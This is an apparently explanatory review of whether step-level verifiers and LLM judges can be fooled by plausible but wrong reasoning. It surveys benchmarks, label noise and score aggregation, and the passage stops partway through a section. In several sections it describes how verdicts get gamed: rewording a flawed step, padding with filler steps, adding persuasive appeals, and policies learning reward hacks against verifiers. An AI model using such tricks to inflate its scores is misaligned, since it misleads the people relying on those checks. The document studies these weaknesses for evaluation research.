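# Can step-level verifiers be fooled by confident, plausible but wrong reasoning?

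## What is a step-level verifier, and what counts as fooling it?

A step-level verifier is a model that judges each step of a piece of reasoning, usually one written by another language model. Language models work through problems in mathematics, science and programming by writing out intermediate steps before answering, and developers use verifiers to separate good attempts from bad ones.

Verifiers have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N solutions to a problem, and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. (A related use is search, where the scores determine which partial solutions to continue.) In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generates many solutions, each solution receives a reward, and training makes high-reward solutions more likely. If a verifier supplies the reward, the policy may learn to repeat any mistake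 the verifier approves.

### Why check the steps at all

An outcome check is simpler than a step-level verifier. It compares the final answer with a known one and ignores the reasoning before it. In mathematics, this works well for judging final answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that rule-based answer checkers have a precision of 0.99 or better, meaning almost every answer they accept is right.

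But a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, and an outcome check still rewards it in full. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark *ProcessBench* (2025) by paying experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the earliest error, if any, in each of 3,400 solutions from twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. These percentages are probably out of date because the models are from 2024 or earlier, but the share rose with difficulty for every model.

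Other tasks have no final answer to compare. In a proof, for example, the question already states the conclusion, so only the steps can be graded. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that made step-level checking popular, predicts that easily checked answers will become rarer as models move to more complex work.

### Two kinds of verifier, three things to predict

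A process reward model (PRM) gives each reasoning step a numerical score. Developers typically build one by replacing a language model's output layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a number, and they read that number at the end of each step. One pass over the solution yields all the scores, so a PRM takes little compute to run. A generative verifier instead writes a critique and then gives a verdict. Some developers train a model specially for this, while others prompt a general-purpose model, which is then called an LLM judge. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues found that generative verifiers typically beat verifiers that output only scores when both use the same base model, especially at picking the best of several answers, but usually take longer.

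In either format, the score can mean different things. It may indicate whether the current step is correct, taken together with what came before. It may be used to locate the first error, as in *ProcessBench*, where the verifier must output the number of the earliest faulty step, or −1 if there is none. Or it may estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from this point on, which is called the step's value.

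An example from *ProcessBench* shows why first errors get special treatment. A model had to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduced 568° to 208° and noted that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but then wrongly concluded that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and answered 28°. The symmetry gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so the answer is 152°. The steps after the false formula follow validly from it, and whether to call them correct is a matter of convention. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling each solution only up to its first mistake.

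A step's correctness does not determine its value. A wrong step may have high value if the model tends to notice the error and recover, while a correct opening to a very hard problem may have a value near zero. A verifier that estimates value can therefore score a wrong step highly even when its estimate is accurate.

### Where the labels come from

Developers train a PRM on individually labelled steps, and the first labels came from human annotators. Lightman and colleagues had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as the dataset PRM800K.

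For most of the project, the team ranked new solutions with their current best PRM and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers first. Because the PRM scored these "convincing wrong-answer" solutions highly, it must have misjudged at least one step in each. Labelling ran in ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM between them. In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM stood in for the human labellers, a similar selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. The first large step-level dataset was therefore built partly by searching for reasoning that fooled a verifier. However, the search covered only solutions written by one fixed model, and the team deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the study.

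Human labels are expensive, so many later projects replaced them with sampled continuations. In this method, often called Monte Carlo estimation, a model finishes a partial solution several times, and the label depends on how many of the endings reach the known answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations and labelled a step correct if any of them succeeded. Stricter thresholds gave worse verifiers in their tests.

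Suppose a step is wrong, but one continuation in ten still reaches the right answer. The chance that at least one of eight continuations does so is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step is labelled "correct" more often than not. Now suppose a step is right, but the problem is so hard that only one continuation in ten succeeds. The chance that all eight fail is 43%, in which case the step is labelled "wrong". The procedure treats the two steps identically because it measures how likely the solution is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes much of the label noise in PRM training to this mismatch. Correcting the labels during training improved step-level error detection by as much as 27 percentage points.

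The third source is model critiques, in which a strong language model judges each step. Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources on *ProcessBench*, whose F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on correct ones. A PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with continuation labels had an average F1 of 40.1. Training on the same solutions with critique labels gave 46.5, and training on 264,000 human-labelled samples gave 56.5. The order reversed on best-of-8 selection, which is graded by final answer alone, but the gaps were small: 65.9% with continuation labels, 65.3% with critique labels and 64.9% with human labels.

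That reversal points to a second pressure on PRMs to judge outcomes rather than steps. Developers who tune PRMs for best-of-N accuracy favour whatever predicts a correct answer, including tolerance of bad steps that happen to lead to one. Zhang and colleagues found that four openly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40% of responses. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), by Jia, Fang and colleagues, describes an extreme case. The team trained a PRM on final-answer labels alone and used its lowest step score as the score for the whole response. The PRM soon gave meaningful predictions only at the last step and a trivial constant everywhere else, so it was effectively an outcome model.

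Critique labels avoid this drift, but any error the critic misses stays unmarked. To reduce these errors, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the critique and the continuations agreed on the error's location, about 40% of the data. *ScalePRM* (2025) does not use known answers and instead has a model review the critiques. The reviewer's instructions list a right verdict with a wrong explanation as a failure, which accuracy figures do not capture.

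### From step scores to one score

Selecting among solutions requires a single score for each one, as do many training methods. Common ways to combine the step scores are to take the lowest, take the last, multiply them all, or average them. In an invented example, a PRM scores the four steps of a wrong solution 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.92, and the error is in the third step. Rewording that step without fixing the error raises its score to 0.85. The other candidate is a correct but less polished solution to the same problem.

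| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Last step | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, original wording | 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Wrong, third step reworded | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Correct | 0.88, 0.80, 0.90, 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

With the original wording, the correct solution scores higher under three of the four rules. The last-step rule favors the wrong solution because it ignores the low score in the middle. After the rewording, the wrong solution scores higher under all four. The minimum and the product heavily penalize a solution when the PRM flags one of its steps, so they also change the most when rewording hides the error in that step.

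The mean has its own weakness, because filler steps can raise it without disguising the error. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. If a solution has k steps with average score r, and someone inserts m filler steps with average score f, the mean changes by m/(k + m) × (f − r). Filler therefore raises the mean whenever it scores above the existing average. Four harmless restatements at 0.95 would lift the original wrong solution from 0.74 to 0.85. The minimum would stay at 0.20, and the product would fall.

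The right rule for combining scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the product approximates the probability that the whole chain is correct, while the minimum rates the chain by its weakest step. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which did marginally better than the minimum in their tests (78.2% against 77.6%) and slightly penalised long solutions. If the scores estimate eventual success, multiplying them counts the same chance of success several times. For PRMs with continuation labels, Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked clearly better, which amounts to using the PRM as an outcome model. The choice of rule also affects what a policy learns in training.

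### What counts as being fooled

A verifier is fooled when it accepts wrong reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was meant to deceive. Such a verdict is a false acceptance. Much of the literature calls it a "false positive", but usage is inconsistent. *ScalePRM* uses that term for a sound step marked as wrong, the reverse of Gupta and Joshi's usage.

On a given set of solutions, a verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions it rejects. The false acceptance rate is one minus the TNR. Neither rate means much alone, since a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect TPR and a TNR of zero.

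Both rates also depend on what "correct" means. Accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is proper if the designer cares only about final answers, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false acceptance if the designer cares about valid reasoning. The stricter definition is the natural one for a step-level verifier, because an outcome check would be enough to judge final answers.

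Even with a fairly high TNR, many of the solutions a verifier approves can be wrong. Suppose a model attempts 100 hard problems and gets 80 wrong, and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8. The verifier would accept 18 correct solutions and 16 wrong ones, so nearly half of what it approves would be wrong.

Soundness is a stronger property than a high TNR, which is an average over a collected set of texts. A sound verifier accepts no wrong reasoning that anyone could write, even if the author is trying to get it accepted. A verifier with a TNR of 0.99 on a benchmark may still accept any wrong solution that contains a certain phrase, if no text in the benchmark contains that phrase.

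### Three pressures

The mildest test of a verifier is whether it catches the ordinary mistakes a model makes while trying to solve a problem. Lightman and colleagues' PRM missed a subtle one in a probability problem. Alice and Bob have identical bags, each holding one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag into Bob's, and then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The model counted 30 possible outcomes, reasoned that five colours allow five matching exchanges, and answered 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him and can return either, so there are ten matching exchanges and the answer is 1/3.

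Best-of-N selection makes even ordinary verifier errors matter more, because it picks the highest-scoring attempt. If the verifier gives 2% of wrong attempts a very high score, a batch of 100 wrong attempts has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Lightman and colleagues saw a slight effect of this kind on their easiest problems, where accuracy with their outcome-trained model fell slightly as the number of samples grew, while accuracy with the PRM held steady.

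Text written to mislead is harder for a verifier to judge. A person or model alters the reasoning by planting an error where the verifier is likely to miss it, adding confident phrases, or padding the solution with filler. This may take only a few tries and some idea of what the verifier responds to.

A verifier is under the most pressure when a policy is trained on its scores. The policy can learn to fool it without anyone intending deception, because the policy produces a very large number of solutions and each update shifts it toward whatever scored well, whether or not the score was deserved. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes false acceptances used as rewards as "attractors" of the training process. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V (2026) built a setting in which a program could compute exactly how faithful a model's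 stated reasons were. Training against a verifier that checked only whether the stated reasons sufficed for the decision raised that verifier's score to 0.940, but true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667 because the model had learned to pad its list of reasons.

Average accuracy on ordinary errors is a poor guide to this last situation, mainly because it counts errors without regard to whether a policy can learn to cause them. One verifier might accept a random 10% of wrong solutions, while another accepts only the 1% that contain a particular phrase. The second would look ten times better on a benchmark. In training, however, the first verifier's errors follow no pattern the policy can learn, and correct solutions still earn more reward on average. The second verifier gives full reward to wrong solutions that contain the phrase, so a policy that happens to produce the phrase can learn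 to use it more often. The false acceptance rate can then climb from 1% toward 100% without any change to the verifier.

Experiments that Gupta and Joshi collected support this, though most used answer checkers rather than step-level verifiers. In one, experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained with clean rewards. In another, experimenters made a checker accept any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

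The errors a verifier sees also change during training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a policy in training moves away from the kind of text the verifier was trained on, so the verifier has to extrapolate. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose true negative rate dropped from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the solutions got stronger, presumably because a stronger model's remaining mistakes look more like correct work. They conclude that tests on a fixed set of solutions may understate how often a policy in training will find errors it can exploit, though they found no study that had measured this gap directly.

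## How often do verifiers accept wrong reasoning that was not written to deceive them?

Current models accept between about a quarter and three-fifths of the flawed proofs in VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs in hard university-level mathematics. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) released it as part of *AdvancedMathBench*. The problems come from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Experts with doctoral-level training judged each proof and marked errors as fatal if they break the argument or recoverable if they need only a small correction.

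One proof in the set has both a fatal error and a recoverable one. A model tried to show that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It showed that any curve where the perimeter is stationary must be a circle, and concluded that the circle is the minimum. That follows only if a shortest curve exists, which the proof never established, so the experts marked the last step as a fatal error. They marked an earlier mix-up of two sign conventions as recoverable.

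Each verifier had to judge the proofs without a reference solution and list the errors it found. Kong and colleagues first scored only the verdict. They then scored it again, taking the reasons into account, by having another model compare the verifier's explanation with the experts' notes. The last column of the table applies the verdict-only rates to a pool of proofs in which 30% are valid.

| Verifier | TPR | TNR | TNR with credit for reasons | Valid share of accepted proofs |
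|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 40% |

GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting (GPT-5.5-xhigh) rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but also 21.1% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof and 62.1% of the flawed ones.

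When scoring also took into account the reasons for each rejection, the average TNR of the eleven models fell by 12.3 points, from 57.5 to 45.2. A rejection that misses the fatal error still gets half credit, so 45.2 is not the percentage of flawed proofs rejected for the right reason. Dividing each model's adjusted TNR by its original TNR gives its average credit per rejection, which was about 0.75 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus rejected far fewer flawed proofs than GPT-5.5-xhigh but explained its rejections better, perhaps because it mainly rejected proofs with obvious errors.

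Most of the missed errors were gaps in the argument rather than false statements. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted, 51 contained an unjustified leap, meaning a substantial claim supported by little more than "clearly" or "it follows". Another 14 were incomplete, for instance because they left out a case. Computational mistakes accounted for 15 and false mathematical facts for only 5. Leaps were also the most common missed error for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker verifier. A verifier may miss a gap because it can fill in the missing argument itself and there is no false statement to detect.

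### How typical are these proofs?

These rates are worse than one should expect on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that were hard to judge. They had Intern-S2-Preview-35B check each candidate several times and kept the plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. They also counted a proof as incorrect if its only flaw was a recoverable slip, so some of the false acceptances are of essentially sound arguments.

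The experts' labels are not perfectly reliable either. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two expert graders of a separate set of 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors gave the same mark out of seven in 58% of cases and came within one point in 85%. A verdict of valid or invalid leaves less room for disagreement, but some of a verifier's apparent errors are probably errors in the labels.

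Other tests find that models lean towards accepting. *QEDBench* (2026) compared model judges with human experts on university-level proofs and found that several judges gave higher scores than the experts did, by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. For comparison, the experts gave the best proof-writing model an average score of 0.91. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, which has easier problems. They also cite an exception, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. However, the wrong solutions in that test were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot.

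Kong and colleagues tested none of the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Recent models do better on some other checking tasks. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a verifier was 97% accurate at judging whether specified requirements had been met, both when built on GPT-5.6 Sol and when built on Claude Fable 5.1. The GPT-5.6 Sol version wrongly marked 21 requirements as met and 44 as unmet.

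An unrelated benchmark, also called *VerifierBench* (2026), found the opposite bias. It had 19 models write programs to check the work of AI agents, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first. All 19 models' programs were better at rejecting bad work than at accepting good work. But a program can inspect a file or database directly, and an informal proof has nothing comparable to inspect. Neither result shows how often the newest models accept a flawed proof.

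### From error rates to accepted proofs

The share of accepted proofs that are valid also depends on the share of all checked proofs that are valid. For hard problems, 30% is a realistic figure for the latter. On the doctoral-level problems in *AdvancedMathBench*, the eleven models produced valid proofs 29% of the time on average, according to Kong and colleagues' automatic verification pipeline.

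Given 1,000 such proofs, 300 valid and 700 flawed, GPT-5.5-xhigh at its measured rates would accept 237 valid proofs and 187 flawed ones, so 56% of its accepted proofs would be valid. Claude Opus 4.8 at its measured rates would accept 289 valid and 435 flawed, so only 40% would be valid, not much better than the 30% without a verifier.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is about 3.0 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's TPR is higher, but its acceptances are weaker evidence that a proof is valid because it also accepts most flawed proofs.

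With either verifier, an accepted proof is more likely to be valid if it comes from a better author. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right in the second round of First Proof, a test organised by mathematicians. If 65% of proofs were valid, 85% of the proofs GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted would be valid, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of that improvement comes from the author. These figures all use error rates from proofs chosen to be difficult, so both verifiers should do better on an ordinary mix.

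### Step-level errors in olympiad solutions

*Hard2Verify* tests whether verifiers can also find the faulty step. To build it, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Experts in mathematics spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked adequate support or relied on an earlier wrong step.

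The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct. GPT-5 accepted 36 of those and 10 of the 158 flawed ones, so 78% of the solutions it accepted were correct. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41 correct solutions and 65 flawed ones, so 39% of the solutions it accepted were correct. Some older models rejected few solutions. GPT-4.1 caught 20% of the flawed ones and Llama-3.3-70B caught 16%.

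These figures overstate how well the verifiers find errors, because flagging any step counts as rejecting the solution, even if that step is correct. GPT-5 rejected 94% of flawed solutions but caught 79% of the individual wrong steps. When asked for the first error in a flawed solution, it named the right step 63% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 90% of the wrong steps as correct.

Verifiers can score much lower on *Hard2Verify* than on *ProcessBench*, the earlier standard test for locating first errors. The F1 of the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*, and that of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems and solutions written by stronger models. Far more of its questions are open-ended, so a verifier can less often rely on recognising the final answer.

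Pandit and colleagues describe two wrong steps that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, marked correct. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as a polynomial identity, which must hold everywhere. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 missed a case in a proof by cases. It claimed that any number other than an even integer could be written as an odd integer m plus a fraction β of at least 2/3, which ignores numbers just above an even integer, such as 2.1.

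Verifiers can also miss errors in mathematics they do not know well. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested a model on 21 research-level proofs with known expert verdicts. When asked to check each proof as a whole, the model caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed looked rigorous but contained incorrect mathematics that was unfamiliar to the model. When Sun made the model justify each step in detail, it rejected all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the valid proofs. The sample is too small to give reliable rates.

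### When the author and the verifier are alike

A verifier may miss an error because it would have made the same one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as solvers and verifiers on nine benchmarks. Models that solved more problems correctly were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Models with more similar solutions also accepted each other's wrong answers more often, even across families.

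This could be a preference for familiar reasoning, but Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for why self-checking helped strong models so little. Some models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses an error the first time, it is likely to miss it again, even if it has no preference for its own work. Under either explanation, a different model is the better verifier. The study graded final answers, not steps, and none of its models had more than 72 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size for frontier models checking proofs.

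A verifier can seem to favor its own solutions when their errors are just harder to spot. This probably happened in *Hard2Verify*, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions.

The bias can persist even when the verifier cannot see the author's working. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and checks proofs for open research problems. In early versions, the same model wrote and verified proofs in separate calls. The paper reports that the model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, but gives no error rate for those versions.

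The finished system did much better, even with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. If nearly all of the other 197 were flawed, a verifier with GPT-5.5's error rate on VerifierBench would have wrongly accepted about 50 of them. The difference may arise because VerifierBench leaves out proofs that are trivial to judge, or because QED checks the problem statement, the citations and the logical structure before going through the argument step by step. Seventeen acceptances is also a small sample, since a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 17 right.

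Favouritism seems weaker when the judge has something to compare an answer with. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), when three recent judges from Anthropic and OpenAI had full reference answers, they shifted scores by less than one percentage point, both for their own family's answers and for others. With only fragmentary references, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured its own family by 1.4 points. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which gives judges a grading rubric, found no leniency towards models from the same company. Neither benchmark involves proofs, and a verifier reading a new proof usually has no reference.

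### Process reward models and reasoning models

Process reward models (PRMs) also work less well on reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. Many PRMs were trained on the shorter, tidier solutions of earlier models. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) used PRMs to guide seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of ordinary instruction-tuned mathematical models but did not help reasoning models, and sometimes made their results worse.

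To find out why, the team examined Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into individual features. They found that 80% of the reasoning features they analysed responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters, instead of mathematical content. The share of the score that formatting determines could differ from 80%, because some features matter far more than others. The finding also doesn't establish that the PRM accepts too many wrong steps, since bad guidance can also come from rejecting good ones.

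In *Hard2Verify*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B marked 78% of wrong steps as correct. It also rejected 44% of the fully correct solutions, because a single low step score was enough to fail a solution.

Formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the *Hard2Verify* solutions are orderly, exam-style proofs. ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, which its developers designed for long reasoning traces, still accepted 87% of their wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues suggest that training contributes, because many PRMs learn to predict whether a solution will eventually succeed rather than whether a step is justified.

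### Do better provers make better verifiers?

Models that write better proofs are better at rejecting flawed ones, but not clearly better at verification overall. Kong and colleagues compared the eleven models' proof-writing and verification scores on the same 31 doctoral-level problems, using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match on a scale from −1 to 1. When verification scores included credit for reasons, proof-writing ability had a correlation of 0.784 with TNR but −0.492 with TPR. Its correlation with the balanced F1 score, which combines the two, was only 0.214.

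This pattern would appear if better provers were mainly stricter, rather than better at telling valid proofs from flawed ones. Signal detection theory separates these two. In its simplest version, the theory assumes the verifier gives each proof a quality score and accepts those above a threshold. If the scores of valid and flawed proofs follow two normal curves with equal spread, the distance between the curves' means is d′ = z(TPR) + z(TNR), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves d′ the same.

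From the verdict-only rates on the full benchmark, d′ is about 1.4 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. Ten of the eleven models fall between 1.2 and 1.5, with GPT-5.2 lower at 0.8. On these assumptions, GPT-5.5-xhigh and Claude Opus 4.8 are about equally good at telling valid proofs from flawed ones, and the large gap in their false acceptance rates comes almost entirely from how readily each accepts a proof. Stricter instructions might therefore make Opus reject many more flawed proofs, but also more valid ones. Selecting hard-to-judge proofs may also have hidden real differences between the models.

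Verifiers do seem to need some ability to solve the problems. On *Hard2Verify*, the models that caught the fewest errors were roughly those weakest at mathematics. But checking need not require as much skill as solving. When the three models that wrote the solutions graded their own work, they labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly on almost every problem.

A verifier can also miss kinds of errors that it rarely makes in its own proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, only 2 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failed proofs were wrong because of structural errors, such as an omitted case or a reference to the wrong earlier step. As a verifier, it missed 25 such errors in other models' proofs.

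High proving scores are weak evidence that the newest models will catch flawed informal arguments. In Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 100%, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 99%. That benchmark asks for formal proofs, and a computer program checks every step, so a model can get a perfect score without having to notice a gap in someone else's informal argument.

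## Do confident wording and long explanations sway the verdict?

Telling an LLM judge that an expert has checked a solution usually changes the solution's score very little. A coherent explanation supporting a wrong answer has a much larger effect, even when it contains no persuasive language. Nearly all the evidence comes from judges that grade whole answers, so it applies only indirectly to verifiers that score individual steps.

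### Claims added to a solution

*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of persuasion on 14 LLM judges. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six mathematics sets, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college level. Each judge scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. Some sentences cited the judge's own past verdicts, an expert's approval or the agreement of 93% of people. Others flattered the judge, asked for fairness in return for the author's effort, pleaded difficult circumstances, or suggested that a model built for logic would naturally agree.

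The paper concentrates on four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The largest increase in their scores was 8.0%, when an appeal to consistency with past verdicts raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one problem set from 3.88 to 4.19. Counting only the cases where scores rose, appeals to consistency added 3.55% on average and appeals to authority 2.49%. Over all 24 combinations of judge and problem set, the averages calculated from the published figures are about 3.2% for consistency and 1.5% for authority. Pleas for pity lowered the score in 17 of the 24 combinations.

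Persuasion mostly lowered the scores GPT-4o gave. Its average score fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and problem set. The claim that 93% of people agreed lowered the average on all six sets, by 2.6% to 6.5%. At the other extreme, the average score from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, rose by 53% on one set after a claim that experts approved.

For most judges, the effect of persuasion was much smaller than the error they made without it. All the solutions were wrong, but without persuasion Qwen2.5-14B gave them average scores between 3.0 and 3.7, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them between 3.9 and 4.4. Raising a score of 3.5 by 3.55% adds only 0.12 points. The high baseline scores may be partly reasonable, because the judges had to consider clarity and completeness as well as correctness. They also had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out a check of the solution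 first.

A small bonus can still matter in best-of-N selection, where the candidates may have nearly equal scores. When Qwen2.5-14B compared two solutions to each of 100 problems, adding an appeal to consistency to the first solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. Ties fell from 23% to 17.5%, while the second solution's wins barely changed, so the appeal seems to have broken ties more than it reversed verdicts. Two appeals together had more effect than one. Combining consistency with an appeal to the judge's identity raised the scores Qwen2.5-14B gave by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the problem set.

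Newer judges seem to resist some of the same tricks. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each judge compared two answers, one of which was known to be better. The team measured how often an irrelevant cue changed the verdict, then subtracted how often it changed when they only repeated the prompt. They called a judge biased only if the remaining effect was clearly above 5 verdicts in 100.

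By that standard, a claim that most people preferred the worse answer did not bias any of the five. The claim appeared in the instructions, not in the answer, so the test does not exactly replicate the earlier one. Invented citations did change the 2026 judges' verdicts when the team attached them to the better answer, which suggests that the judges penalized answers for them. If so, a false appeal to authority would now tend to hurt the solution that contains it. But some of the citations were implausible, and the team did not test real ones.

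Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. Most such models are language models retrained for the purpose, which makes them similar to PRMs. The decision models were more biased than the 2026 LLM judges. Beyond chance, the claimed majority changed 6% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts, but 26% and 27% of the verdicts from two decision models built on it. The cause could be the lack of a written explanation, the retraining, or the format of the request.

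In the tests of citations, claimed majorities, emotional tone and answer order, the typical decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts. These changes would matter if the probability served as a reward, but not if only the verdict were used. The study included no PRMs, which seem to react very little to rewording alone.

### Confident and hedged wording

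A solution can also express confidence or doubt without claiming that anyone approved it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a benchmark that adds phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. In its question-answering test, judges received a reference answer and decided whether a second answer was correct.

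Expressing doubt had a much larger effect than expressing confidence. Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they had no marker of confidence or doubt, 38% when they sounded confident and 13% when they sounded doubtful. Its acceptance of correct answers fell from 95% to 48% when they sounded doubtful. The larger Llama-3-70B was steadier, accepting 32% of the unmarked wrong answers, 26% of the confident ones and 24% of the doubtful ones. Its acceptance of correct answers fell by only 3 points when they sounded doubtful. Human judges based their verdicts on the content and ignored the markers.

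Wrong answers were therefore most likely to pass when stated plainly, less likely with confident phrases, and least likely with open doubt. An author who wanted approval would do best to state everything plainly, and a policy trained on such verdicts might learn to stop admitting uncertainty. However, this evidence comes only from 2024 judges grading short factual answers and responses to simple instructions.

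Tone still affects newer judges. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, rewriting one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone affected the decision models more than any other cue. A typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had the emotional tone, and the 2026 LLM judges also showed the bias. But both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity and coherence, which the rewriting may have damaged. The result shows that judges penalize emotional writing in mathematical or scientific answers, which is different from accepting a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

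### The presence of an explanation

A long explanation could raise a wrong answer's score because it is long or because it supports the answer. Length alone does not seem to raise scores from recent LLM judges. In the same study, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave higher scores for padding, but all five of the 2026 judges gave lower scores for it.

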